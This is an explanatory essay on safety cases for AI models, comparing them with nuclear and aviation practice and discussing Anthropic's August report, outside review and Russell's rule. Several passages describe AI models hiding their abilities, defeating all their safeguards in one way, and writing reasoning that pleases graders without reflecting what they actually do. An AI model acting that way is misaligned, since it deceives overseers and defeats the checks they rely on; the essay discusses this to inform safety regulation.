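British regulators formally introduced safety cases for nuclear plants in 1965. The operator argues that the plant is safe enough, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. In a safety case for AI, the developer can argue that a model is too weak to cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to try to cause it.

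The simplest argument that a model poses little risk is that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and this can be very convincing. A program that only sorts holiday photographs can't kill everyone, however badly it malfunctions, and showing that doesn't take three million years of testing. But the argument gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic's August report depends heavily on the claim that its models probably can't do much in secret. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, and that it might be wrong, since models would be hiding the relevant abilities.

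Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, developers have to rely on safeguards and on the model not attempting harm. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each with a one-in-100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But a one-in-1,000 chance of a hidden flaw that defeats all three would raise the total to slightly above one in 1,000. A model capable enough to understand its own safeguards could defeat all three in the same way.

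*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Too often, it says, a developer builds a model, finds nothing dangerous and concludes that the model is safe to release. Aircraft safety depends on careful engineering decisions throughout the design as well as on tests. A proper safety case would begin before training, for example with a decision to avoid a design that hides the model's reasoning.

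According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to pressure from graders during training. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good to a grader but doesn't reflect what the model is doing. Tests that rely on reading the reasoning might miss this, so a safety case has to cover the training as well as the finished model.

Some researchers doubt that safety cases will help. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, worries that writing one encourages bad reasoning and would rather developers concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that writing a good safety case involves gathering evidence of risk throughout development. But they share his worry about "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to justify a decision it has already made.

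A safety case missed a serious hazard in military aviation, an industry with much more experience than AI. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the fire hazard that probably caused the crash.

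A regulator could guard against this by having independent experts challenge the argument, as METR did with Anthropic's. Anthropic's current policy requires a full outside review only if a report both covers models that could automate AI research and leaves out important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one, but did not for the August report.

Under Russell's rule, a company that can't show its system is safe may not release it. We already treat medicines this way. A drug company can't sell an untested pill, even if a trial would be too difficult.

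Developers probably could not show that the most powerful AI systems meet a limit as strict as Russell's, at least for now, so his rule would amount to a ban on those systems. Supporters of the rule should say so. Developers could still release any model that is clearly too weak to cause a catastrophe. A government that found this too strict could choose a looser limit, or regulate how developers build and train their models, as aviation regulators do with software. In either case, it would have to tell the public how much risk remained, or admit that nobody knew.
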